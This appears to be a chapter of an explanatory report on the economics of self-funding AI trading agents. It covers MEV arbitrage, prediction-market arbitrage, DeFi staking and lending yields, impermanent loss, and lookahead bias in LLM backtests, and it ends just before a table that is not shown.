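### Professional firms use the same models

Established firms can rent the same models that an agent uses. A 2026 Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor describes quantitative funds that use language models to interpret news, hedge funds that use them to draft memos and banks that use them to detect fraud. JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny are among the firms that have adopted the technology widely. A better model therefore also helps an agent's competitors, who can combine it with private research and cheaper trading.

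Jim Moran, who follows public trading contests between AI models, expects that an agent from one of these contests would do better inside a top hedge fund. Jay Azhang, whose company runs such a contest, says models cannot make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them. His company sells tools for building trading agents, so it has an interest in this view. But both opinions fit the finding, mentioned earlier, that hedge funds earn more after adopting generative AI. The funds already had the data and trading systems that an independent agent lacks.

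Established firms mostly keep a person involved when models trade real money, which adds a delay that an independent agent avoids. A few have gone further, including Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models. It also tests how well the models predict company earnings from filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time. This is promising for slow trading on public information, but a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

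Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He suspects that models lack practical techniques because trading firms keep them secret, so they never appear in training data. He also thinks that outsiders may notice things established firms miss, and that anyone who finds a profitable method will keep quiet about it. Such secrecy makes the lack of public success stories weaker evidence against trading agents, though it would also hide any success that established firms have had with the models.

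## Bots that compete for profits on blockchains and prediction markets

Trading on blockchains looks fairer than trading on the stock market. Anyone can read the contents of a decentralised exchange's pools for free, and the exchange accepts orders from any wallet without checking who owns it. Some trades don't require the trader's own capital, because lending programs offer flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender loses nothing and the borrower loses only the transaction fee.

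But if an agent can detect a profitable trade and borrow the money for it, so can hundreds of other programs.

### One arbitrage, step by step

Suppose two automated market makers trade ether against stablecoins, and each charges a 0.3% fee. The first pool holds 1,000 ether and $3,000,000, for a quoted price of $3,000. The second holds 1,000 ether and $3,090,000, for a quoted price of $3,090. A bot buys 6 ether from the first pool for $18,163 and sells it to the second for $18,374, for a gross profit of $211. The profit would be $540 at the quoted prices, but fees and price impact reduce it. Buying and selling 12 ether instead would lose about $15.

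Only the first bot to trade gets the $211, because its trade leaves a gap too small to cover the fees. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and specialised firms called builders decide the order within most blocks. The bots, known as searchers, therefore offer the builder a payment to go first.

Suppose a second searcher finds the same gap, but its program buys only 4 ether, which would earn $190. It can bid up to $190, so the first searcher has to bid slightly more and keeps about $21. If the second searcher improves its program, that $21 disappears too. Builders in turn bid to have their block added, so they pass much of the money on to the people who maintain the blockchain.

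*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and co-authors, described an early form of this bidding, in which bots raised their transaction fees to get ahead of each other. The paper called the profit from ordering transactions "miner extractable value" because miners chose the order at the time. This profit is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### Arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges

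The price of ether usually changes first on large centralised exchanges such as Binance, where trades are almost instant. The price in a pool on Ethereum cannot change until the next block. When ether rises on Binance, a searcher can buy it from the pool at the old price and sell it on Binance, at the expense of the people who deposited money in the pool.

In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified 7.2 million of these trades by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimate that the searchers made $233.8 million, about 0.1% of the value they traded, and paid roughly 61% of those earnings to builders. The table shows some of the searchers, most under names the researchers invented.

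| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Median profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | $1.65 |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | $0.86 |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | $1.15 |
| Shen | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | $3.77 |
| Maokai | $4.4 million | $1.1 million | $3.3 million | $35.13 |
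| Poppy | $0.37 million | $0.17 million | $0.20 million | $13.43 |
| Graves | $0.17 million | $0.35 million | −$0.18 million | −$19.34 |

These profit estimates are probably too high. Wu and colleagues could see only the blockchain half of each trade, so they estimated the other half from Binance prices and ignored the searcher's own effect on those prices. They also left out the cost of salaries and servers. On the other hand, SCP and Wintermute are each integrated with a builder, so part of what they paid stayed within the same business, while a newcomer would have to pay an outsider.

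The three largest searchers made 73% of the total revenue over the period, and their share had reached about 90% by early 2025. Trades per day rose about sevenfold, but only 11 of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues tracked were still active at the end. The market was already concentrated between May and July 2023, when a single searcher made 55.7% of the arbitrage trades identified, according to an earlier study cited in *Second Thoughts* (2026).

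An agent with only a wallet cannot make these trades, because it also needs an account at a centralised exchange, which normally requires a verified identity. Even with an account, it would pay higher fees than the roughly 0.017% that Wu and colleagues assume for searchers, which is Binance's lowest rate. An ordinary customer pays about 0.1%, which would take most of the average revenue before any payment to the builder.

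### Failed attempts on cheaper blockchains

Transactions cost much less on rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions separately and store a record of them on Ethereum. Low fees help a small agent, but they also let its competitors attempt many more transactions.

On Ethereum, many transactions wait in a public queue, where searchers can study them before bidding, but most rollups have no such queue. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), bots on these rollups send transactions without knowing whether an opportunity exists, and each transaction checks for one when it runs. Most of these transactions find nothing. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that this kind of arbitrage used more than half of the computing capacity on a family of rollups that includes Base and Optimism.

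Suppose a typical price gap is worth $5 and each attempt costs one cent. Bots can profit by sending more attempts until there are about 500 for every gap, when they break even as a group. An agent that joins them must be better than average at choosing when to try, or it will lose money.

Speed also helps. *When Priority Fails* (2025) studied failed transactions on five rollups and found that bots rarely paid extra to go first, even where they could. On Arbitrum and ZKsync, the failures were concentrated at the very start of blocks, which suggests that bots were racing to arrive first.

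Expanding a rollup's capacity may not make room for newcomers. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) models such an expansion and predicts that speculative attempts will take up a disproportionate share of the added space. It also predicts that the minimum transaction fee determines whether these attempts are profitable, so a strategy that works at today's fee could lose money if the rollup's operators raise it.

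### Sandwich trades

An agent that never looks for MEV can still lose money to searchers when it trades on a decentralised exchange. In a sandwich trade, a bot sees someone's purchase before it goes through and buys the same token first, which raises the price. The victim then buys at the higher price, and the bot sells immediately afterwards.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trader who spent 0.83 ether, or nearly $2,000, on a token called RATO in May 2025. A bot bought first, so the trader received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, a shortfall worth about $115. Ethereum averaged more than 4,400 sandwich trades a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

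Traders can try to avoid this by sending orders through a private channel instead of the public queue, but this doesn't always work. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024. The victims lost a total of $409,237, with a median loss of $27 and a mean of $137. An agent that lost $27 this way every week would lose about $1,400 a year, more than the $1,000 running cost used in earlier examples.

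The risk varies greatly between blockchains. On Ethereum, *No Place to Hide* (2026) counted an average of 59 attacks a day on protected orders in the more recent of two periods. On Solana, a fast and cheap blockchain, there were 20,663 a day even after October 2025, when a group of the network's operators were removed from lists of approved validators. On rollups with private queues, *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most apparent sandwich attacks were probably not real, and that the median one earned about nothing.

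An agent can limit its losses by trading in large pools, where its orders barely move the price, and by setting a minimum number of tokens it will accept. But if the minimum is too high, ordinary price changes will make its orders fail.

### Why prediction-market prices should add up to one

Prediction markets offer a different kind of arbitrage. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The two largest markets are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and uses stablecoins, and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange.

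Suppose three candidates are running for office and exactly one must win. A trader who holds a YES contract on each candidate will receive exactly $1, whoever wins. If the contracts cost 50, 30 and 17 cents, the set costs 97 cents and the trader is certain to make 3 cents. A set of NO contracts pays $2, because two of the three candidates must lose. With n exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the payoffs are

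$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i = n-1$$

where Y and N are the payoffs of the YES and NO contracts. A set that costs less than its payoff offers a riskless profit, provided that the trader can buy every contract before any of the prices change.

The trader may have to wait for this profit. Making 3 cents on 97 cents is a return of 3.1%, and if the election is a year away, the trader might earn more by lending out its stablecoins. Polymarket lets traders exchange a set of NO contracts for cash immediately, but has no equivalent for YES contracts. This difference seems to affect how often gaps appear. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) sampled Polymarket's orders in April and May 2026 and found 2,098 profitable gaps on the YES side but only 36 on the NO side.

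### How much arbitrageurs have made

The best-known estimate, from *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025), is that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The most successful account made $2.0 million, and the top ten together made $8.2 million. About $29 million of the total came from trades across sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and most of the rest came from buying or selling both YES and NO on the same question.

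Much of this may not have been arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped the trades that each account made within about an hour, so someone who bought YES and then bought NO at a good price after the odds moved could count as an arbitrageur, despite having taken a risk in between.

Gebele and colleagues used a much stricter test. They counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought NO contracts and exchanged them within about ten seconds. They excluded trades in YES and NO on the same question, because Polymarket's system keeps those prices consistent. For the same year, they found $291,424 in profit. This test probably misses some slower arbitrage, but it better measures the riskless profit available to a bot. Over the whole period they studied, the total was $1.12 million, and ten addresses made about three-quarters of the profit from exchanging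 NO contracts.

Price gaps in basketball markets can close within seconds. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded the best available prices for 173 games over one month in early 2026. They found only seven usable gaps between the two sides of a single market, and these lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. The 290 gaps between related markets, such as one on the winner and another on the winning margin, lasted a median of 16 seconds.

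A bot that put up to $100 into each of these gaps would have made about $770 in the month. This is trivial for a trading firm but would easily cover the costs of a cheap agent during the season. However, the agent would have to catch every gap before its competitors did. More capital wouldn't add much profit either, because 77% of the gaps between related markets had too few contracts on offer to spend even $100.

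Kalshi's records show who profits from prediction markets more generally. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) grouped traders in Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. The return in the table is profit after fees as a share of the value traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of value traded | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
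| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

An agent could easily make 5,000 trades, but this wouldn't give it the skills of the people and firms in the last row. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) describes most users as competing against professional traders.

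### Where a small agent could still profit

An agent might be able to profit by trading obscure tokens. The smaller searchers in Wu and colleagues' study mostly traded less popular tokens, usually in amounts below $5,000. They made 0.2 to 1.2% per trade before paying builders, whereas the largest searchers made less than 0.1%. Poppy, the smallest by value traded, kept about $200,000, enough to run a $1,000-a-year agent for 200 years. But the study covered only the searchers that traded the most, so it leaves out bots that failed early, and several of the smaller searchers had stopped trading by the end.

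New blockchains might also have wider price gaps until established searchers arrive. Their pools tend to be small, though, and the profit shrinks with the pool. If both pools in the ether example were a hundredth as large, the same 3% gap would be worth about $2. Searchers can also move to a new blockchain quickly if it runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum.

The best opportunity for a language model may be in contracts whose connection is hard to spot. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Shi et al., 2026) found 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 Polymarket contracts. For example, a team must reach a final to win it, so a contract on winning should never cost more than one on reaching the final. In a simulation using past orders, an ideal arbitrageur earned 3.5% a week after spreads and fees. At that rate, an agent with about $550 could cover $1,000 a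 year in costs.

A real agent would earn less than the simulated trader, which took every opportunity in full and had no rivals for the same orders. The 3.5% also covers only trades that had already settled, so it may overrepresent quick ones. But Shi and colleagues found that gaps lasted longer and attracted fewer traders when the relations were harder to discover, and language models can read thousands of contracts cheaply.

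Price gaps between prediction markets can last even longer. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared contracts on the same events across several platforms and found typical price differences of 2 to 4%, even in heavily traded markets. The paper also simulated a trader who always chose the available pair of contracts with the highest annual return and held it until the event was settled. The trader made 1,219% over 800 days from only 15 trades. The simulation assumed typical spreads, and the high return may have depended on small markets that could not absorb much money.

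These trades also carry a risk that ordinary arbitrage doesn't, because the two exchanges can settle similar contracts differently. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's highest temperature using a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who buys YES on one and NO on the other could lose both bets. If each pair costs 97 cents and earns 3 cents when it succeeds, one such loss wipes out the profit from about 32 successful pairs.

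Models have made many mistakes of this kind. When Saguillo and colleagues used one to look for linked election markets, only 13 of the 374 pairs that passed an automatic check were correct. Gebele and Matthes used a more elaborate process that reduced the false-positive rate to below 2% but still missed the difference between the weather stations. An agent would also need to keep money on both platforms until the event was settled, and a Kalshi account requires a legal identity.

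It is uncertain how long any of these opportunities will last, but simpler ones on Polymarket have shrunk quickly. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit from exchanging a set of NO contracts was about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. They suspect that growing competition caused the decline, though changes in the markets may also have contributed. To earn $1,000, an agent would have needed about 1,000 typical exchanges in mid-2024 and about 12,500 in early 2026. Gaps that take careful reading to find may also shrink as more traders use language models to look for them.

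## Income from staking, lending and providing liquidity

An agent can also earn money without trading faster than other bots, by letting people use its capital. Decentralised finance (DeFi), a set of blockchain programs that do the work of banks and exchanges, offers anyone with a funded wallet three ways to do this. An agent can stake ether, lend stablecoins, or deposit both in an exchange's pool.

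### Staking

Ethereum depends on validators, computers that propose and check new blocks. Their owners stake ether, meaning they lock it up as a guarantee of honest work, and the network rewards them with newly created ether. Validators also receive transaction fees from users and the money that searchers bid to have their transactions placed first in a block.

The investment firm Bitwise put the yield from staking ether at 2.63% a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). New ether supplied 2.53 percentage points of this, and fees and MEV together supplied 0.10. The yield was down from 2.81% a quarter earlier, partly because more people were staking and sharing the rewards.

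Most of the reward is new coins, so it comes mainly at the expense of holders who don't stake, whose share of the total supply shrinks. Stakers held 35.9% of all ether, so a reward of 2.53% in new coins increases the supply by about 0.9% a year. A staker's holding grows by 2.63%, but its share of all ether grows by only about 1.7%. Solana's yield is higher, at 5.99%, but The Block's *Ethereum, Solana and Avalanche get busier and cheaper* notes that new coins fund most rewards there too, and stakers hold 69% of the supply. If the whole reward were new coins, a Solana staker's share would grow by about 1.8% a year, almost the same as on Ethereum.

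Running a validator requires at least 32 ether. Smaller holders can join a staking service, which takes a cut. New stakers may also have to wait. *Ethereum Validator Queue*, a page that tracks the network, showed a 42-day delay in one 2026 snapshot. The network can confiscate part of a validator's stake if the validator breaks certain rules. Figment (2026), a staking company, calls this a risk that operators can minimise but never eliminate.

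The price of ether is a much bigger risk. It was $2,356 on 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). By 5 December it had fallen to $1,328, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grayscale Ethereum Staking Mini ETF (ETH) Stock Price, News & Analysis* shows, though it rose 8% the next day. An agent that had staked $38,000 of ether in October could have expected about $1,000 a year in rewards. Six weeks later its stake would have been worth about $21,400 and its rewards about $560 a year, while its server would still have cost the same in dollars.

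### Lending stablecoins

An agent that lends stablecoins avoids this price risk. Aave, a large lending program, pools deposits. Borrowers take stablecoins from a pool and pledge other crypto worth more than the loan. Many borrowers own bitcoin or ether they don't want to sell, and some use the loan to buy more. If the collateral loses too much value, the program sells it to repay the depositors.

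Aave raises the interest rate as borrowers take a larger share of the pool, a share known as its utilisation. When few stablecoins are left, the rate climbs steeply, which attracts new deposits and encourages borrowers to repay. Depositors receive

$$\text{deposit rate} = \text{borrowing rate} \times \text{utilisation} \times (1 - \text{Aave's share})$$

On 28 October 2026, borrowers of USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, paid 4.74% interest on Aave's main Ethereum market and had borrowed 94% of the USDC deposited there, according to the data service Aavescan. Depositors earned about 4.0%, because Aave keeps about a tenth of the interest and 6% of the deposits were not lent out.

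Depositors had earned an average of 3.54% over the previous year. *Sustainability of DeFi Carry Trading Using Stablecoins* (2026) gives an average of 4.98% for the three years to January 2026. By late November the rate had fallen to about 3.03%, according to EconoTimes' *Fluid's USD Coin (USDC) Yield Averaged 7.32% Over 30 Days* (2026).

These are poor returns for the risk. Daodu (2026) points out in *Ethereum Staking Pays About 3% and a 10-Year Treasury Pays 4.8%* that ten-year US government bonds were paying more than staking, and they were also paying more than Aave. A person could buy the bonds through a brokerage account, but an agent with only a wallet cannot open one.

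Depositors can lose money if a hacker finds a flaw in the lending program and empties it. In March 2023 an attacker took nearly $200 million from the lending program Euler, though most of it was later returned. A crash can also make the collateral worth less than the loans before the program can sell it, leaving bad debt that depositors may have to absorb. On 6 December 2026, *Yields by asset*, from the monitoring service ASPERN, listed 22 vaults (programs that invest pooled deposits) with $2.70 billion in total that were lending into markets ASPERN considered impaired.

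A stablecoin can also lose its peg to the dollar. ASPERN found one, apxUSD, trading 16.5% below a dollar. Recovering that loss would take more than four years of interest at Aave's average rate. USDC fell below 90 cents in March 2023, when part of its reserves was stuck in a failed bank. It recovered within days, but an agent that had to pay a bill that weekend would have sold at the low price.

An agent may be unable to withdraw a deposit even if the deposit keeps its value. EconoTimes reports that in late November 2026, depositors in one pool on the lending program Dolomite apparently could not withdraw about $105 million. Less than $10 was available, and three positions made up over 99% of the borrowing. The borrowers may eventually repay, but an agent that cannot pay for its server in the meantime will stop running.

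### What higher yields pay for

Fluid, a rival of Aave, paid an average of 7.32% on USDC in the 30 days to the end of November. Its average for the third quarter was 4.93%, against 3.41% at Aave. EconoTimes links such differences to how much of the borrowing comes from a few large customers. The rate rises when these customers borrow heavily and drops if they repay or move elsewhere.

A higher rate can also compensate for a higher chance of loss. A yield of 7.32% exceeds Aave's 3.03% by enough to offset an extra 4% chance each year of losing the whole deposit. Nobody knows the real chance, and a pool that has never failed looks equally safe whether the chance is 0.1% or 4%.

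Some yields are subsidized. Until May 2022, the Anchor program paid nearly 20% on the stablecoin TerraUSD, far more than its borrowers paid in interest. Reserves covered the difference until the stablecoin collapsed and depositors lost almost everything. Aave's own savings app pays 6%, or up to 7.25% with bonuses, according to CoinLab's *Aave Labs opens its savings app to the public* (2026). Aave's main USDC pool pays about half as much, so the extra money must come from riskier lending or a promotional budget. An agent should not count on a promotion lasting.

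### Providing liquidity

People who deposit assets in an automated market maker earn fees but give up part of the gain when one asset goes up in price, because the pool sells that asset as it rises.

Suppose a pool holds x ether and y stablecoins and keeps their product, k, constant. The quoted price is P = y/x, so the pool must hold √(k/P) ether and √(kP) stablecoins. Each half is worth the same, and the total value is

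$$V = Px + y = 2\sqrt{kP}$$

If the price is multiplied by r, the pool becomes worth 2√(krP). Someone who had kept the original assets in a wallet would have (1 + r)√(kP). The depositor's result compared with simply holding is therefore

$$\frac{2\sqrt{r}}{1+r} - 1$$

Suppose an agent deposits $5,000 of ether and $5,000 of stablecoins in a pool, and the price of ether doubles. Its share of the pool is now worth $14,142, but the same assets in a wallet would be worth $15,000, so the agent is 5.7% behind before counting the fees it earns. The gap is also 5.7% if the price halves, 20% if it quadruples and about 43% if it rises tenfold.

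Traders call this impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to its starting point. The pool still bears a cost when ether rises and then falls back, because it sells ether below the market price on the way up and buys it back above the market price on the way down. Arbitrageurs, such as the searchers who trade between Ethereum and Binance, collect the difference both times.

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis et al., 2022) measures this cost by comparing the pool with an imaginary trader who always holds the same amount of ether but trades at market prices. This comparison removes market risk, while comparing the pool with simply holding the assets also captures gains and losses that depend on which way the market moved.

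A small price move shows where the cost comes from. If ether rises 5%, the agent's share of the pool sells about 2.5% of its $5,000 of ether, or $125 worth. The average selling price is about 2.5% below the new market price, so the agent loses about $3. In general, a move of size δ makes the pool sell δ/4 of its value at a discount of δ/2, which costs δ²/8. The average of δ² is the variance, so the expected loss each day, as a share of the pool's value, is

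$$\frac{\sigma^2}{8}$$

where σ is the daily volatility. At 5%, the loss is about 3 basis points a day, or 11% a year. At 10% it is about 46% a year, which makes pools of obscure tokens especially expensive to supply. A pool of two stablecoins loses almost nothing in normal times, but if one breaks its peg, the pool fills up with the broken one.

The fees have to cover this loss before the depositor makes any profit. With a fee of 0.3% and a daily volatility of 5%, this requires traders to exchange about 10% of the pool's value every day. If a pool earns more than this loss, other people have a reason to add money, and each depositor's share of the fees falls.

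*Impermanent Loss in Uniswap v3* (2021), by Stefan Loesch and co-authors, examined depositors' returns in 17 pools on the largest decentralised exchange. Depositors earned $199.3 million in fees, but their impermanent loss, the amount they lost before fees compared with holding their assets, was $260.1 million. As a group they would have done better by holding, as would about half of them individually. The study is weak evidence about pools today because it covers only a few months of 2021 and some of its authors worked for a competing exchange. Its results also depend on where prices happened to end, because it measured losses against holding.

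On Uniswap v3, depositors can choose the price range in which they offer their assets. A narrow range earns more fees but loses more when the price moves. Choosing ranges well requires forecasting volatility and trading volume, so skill matters more than in staking or lending. A depositor who sets ranges badly loses money to those who trade against the pool, much as a dealer loses money to better-informed customers.

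### The capital needed to earn $1,000 a year

The table shows how much capital an agent would need at the rates above. It leaves out transaction fees and losses from hacks, bad debt or falling prices.

| Source of income | Annual rate | Capital needed for $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staking ether, third quarter of 2026 | 2.63% | $38,000 |
| Lending USDC on Aave, late November 2026 | 3.03% | $33,000 |
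| Lending USDC on Aave, average for the year to October 2026 | 3.54% | $28,200 |
| Lending USDC on Aave, average for 2023 to January 2026 | 4.98% | $20,100 |
| Lending USDC on Fluid, 30 days to late November 2026 | 7.32% | $13,700 |

Liquidity provision is left out because its return depends on the pool and may be negative. A 1% yearly chance of losing the whole deposit would raise the $28,200 to about $40,000.

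### Agents that look for the best rate

Several companies already offer agents that do this work. Giza's agents monitor rates at lending programs such as Aave and move users' stablecoins to whichever program pays the most. Yu, Zhao and Sui report in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) that Giza had about 30,000 agents managing $6.9 million in November 2025, or roughly $230 each. At 4% a year, $230 would earn about $9.

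Giza advertises an average yield of 15.4%, but even that would earn only about $35. In *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation*, Schmiedl notes that Giza claimed to be twice as profitable as fixed strategies without providing a method, a risk adjustment or an outside check. Yu and colleagues could not check the results on the blockchain because the agents work through their users' separate wallets.

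The accounts have since grown. *The Giza Agent*, by blocmates, gives figures of more than 60,000 agents and $40 million, or about $670 each. Each agent still earns far too little to support itself, but it doesn't have to, because Giza can spread the cost of its software over all of them.

A small account gains little from moving money between lenders. In the third quarter, an agent with $10,000 would have earned 1.52 percentage points more interest on Fluid than on Aave, or $152 over a full year. Asking a cheap model every hour whether to move would cost $174 a year, while a short conventional program could compare the two rates for almost nothing. A language model might be more useful for assessing whether a pool is safe, for example by detecting that three positions account for nearly all of its loans, but it would not need to do this every hour.

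Passive income can therefore support an agent that has enough capital and uses little computing. An agent that rents a server for $5 a month and uses a cheap model to make one decision a day costs about $67 a year to run. At the past year's average rate, a deposit of about $1,900 on Aave would cover that. The agent could run for years if the deposit stayed safe and the rate didn't fall, but each extra $100 a year of computing would require another $2,800 in capital.

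## Backtests that separate skill from luck and from memory of the past

Staking and lending pay so little that an agent with a small bankroll would have to earn most of its income by picking good trades. The cheapest way to test whether it can is a backtest, which simulates its trades on past data. But the language model's training data may cover the test period, and a year of simulated trading is usually too short to tell a skilled agent from a lucky one.

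### Early results and a longer retest

Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the memory problem in their study of ChatGPT and headlines, in which the simulated Sharpe ratio started at 6.54. They used only headlines published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Wang (2026) notes in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that ChatGPT's scores predicted how prices drifted after the news, especially for small companies.

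Researchers soon built complete agents around such models. FinMem gave its model a layered memory of past events, and TradingAgents divided the work among several models acting as analysts, traders and risk managers. Many of these systems beat the market in their developers' backtests, which usually covered a few months.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 of these studies. None fully documented whether its models could have known about the test period, and 11 of the 16 to which the question applied did not address it. Of ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. In another team's reproduction of TradingAgents on five shares over one year, trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

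FINSABER, by Weixian Waylon Li and co-authors, tested trading strategies based on language models over two decades and on more than 100 shares. The advantages reported in earlier studies shrank sharply. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. The models' training data covered most of those years, which should have helped them, so the poor result is more convincing.

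Testing practices still vary between studies. *Agentic Trading* counted 80 studies that simulated or carried out a system's trades. Only 50 reported keeping their training and test data in chronological order, and 47 reported trading costs.

### What a model remembers

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

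*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact index levels, returns and economic statistics from before their cutoff, but none from after it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that instructions to ignore later knowledge did not prevent this recall, and that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues.

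This kind of memory causes look-ahead bias, in which information from after the decision inflates the test result. On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, ticker and the date, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%. If it correctly predicted the rise from the Kodak headline in a backtest, the prediction might therefore come only from memory of the outcome.

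Gao and colleagues also repeated Lopez-Lira and Tang's test of news headlines on dates before the model's training cutoff. A one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. The link was stronger where the model was more likely to recall the outcome, but this extra effect disappeared after the cutoff.

Several studies have estimated how much of a backtested return comes from the model's memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compared trading agents' performance before and after their models' training cutoffs, and Ren and colleagues report that the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62%. At the same volatility, a fall of that size would reduce a backtested return of 20% above the risk-free rate to about 8 to 10% above it. The market also changed between the two periods, so Xu and colleagues caution that such a fall does not prove memory was the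 cause.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, kept the period the same and tried to remove the model's memory of it. Their method runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt to recall what happened, then subtracts the second set of preferences from the first. For the most affected of five small models, this cut the average return on data from 2010 to 2020 by 67%. In 2025, after the three larger models' training ended, it barely changed their average Sharpe ratios, which suggests that it mostly removed memory rather than skill.

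Some of language models' success in backtests reflects real predictive power. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models each trained only on text published by a given year. A strategy based on these models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models, so at least 54 to 62% of the ordinary models' apparent success did not come from memory.

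Asking a model what it knows is a poor safeguard. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past share prices, interest rates and economic statistics. It answered 76% correctly, where guessing would score about 27%, but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. When they told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, it almost never claimed to know the outcome, but its accuracy hardly changed.

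Hiding names and dates works better when done thoroughly. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only price data on Chinese shares, with or without the real ticker. With the ticker, it called one share a "defensive blue-chip" and proposed buying more. Given the same numbers without the ticker, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. They then asked ten models to identify companies and dates from the masked data. Even the best model got both the company within five guesses and the date within seven trading days only 1.5% of the time.

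Memory does not always improve trading. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 earned higher returns when the headlines omitted company names, because its general associations with a company interfered with how it interpreted the news. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with real names than without, even though it remembered much of what had happened. In Wang's trading tests, agents given real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but mainly because they held more shares.

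### Headlines that arrive too early

A backtest's data can reveal future information to the agent even if the model remembers nothing about the period. Suppose a company reports good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so the agent sees the headline before that day's close and buys at the 4 p.m. price. In reality, it could not have bought until after the price had reacted.

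Wang measured this error with a simple trading rule for large US companies in 2026. The rule was to buy a share for a day after a headline reported strong results or a better outlook, and to sell it short after a headline reported weak results or a worse outlook.

| How the backtest handled the news | Trades | Average profit per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by date, traded from close to close | 444 | 32.0 basis points |
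| Shown after publication, traded from the next opening price | 458 | −6.7 basis points |

With $1,000 in each trade, the faulty test shows a profit of about $1,420, while the correct one shows a loss of about $307. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn 103 basis points each in the faulty test but lost 8.3 in the correct one.

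Such errors are easy to miss. Wang planted leaks in 12 recorded runs and tried to catch them by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If this changed anything the agent had seen before that day, future data was leaking. The check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs when the chosen days fell between the agent's weekly decisions, but it caught all 48 leaks when Wang chose the decision days instead.

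### How long a record has to be

Suppose an agent's return above the risk-free rate averages μ a year, with a volatility of σ. Over T years, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the standard error of the average is σ/√T. With S for the Sharpe ratio, μ/σ, the t-statistic is

$$t \approx \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = S\sqrt{T}$$

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. The table shows the Sharpe ratio an agent needs to reach that threshold.

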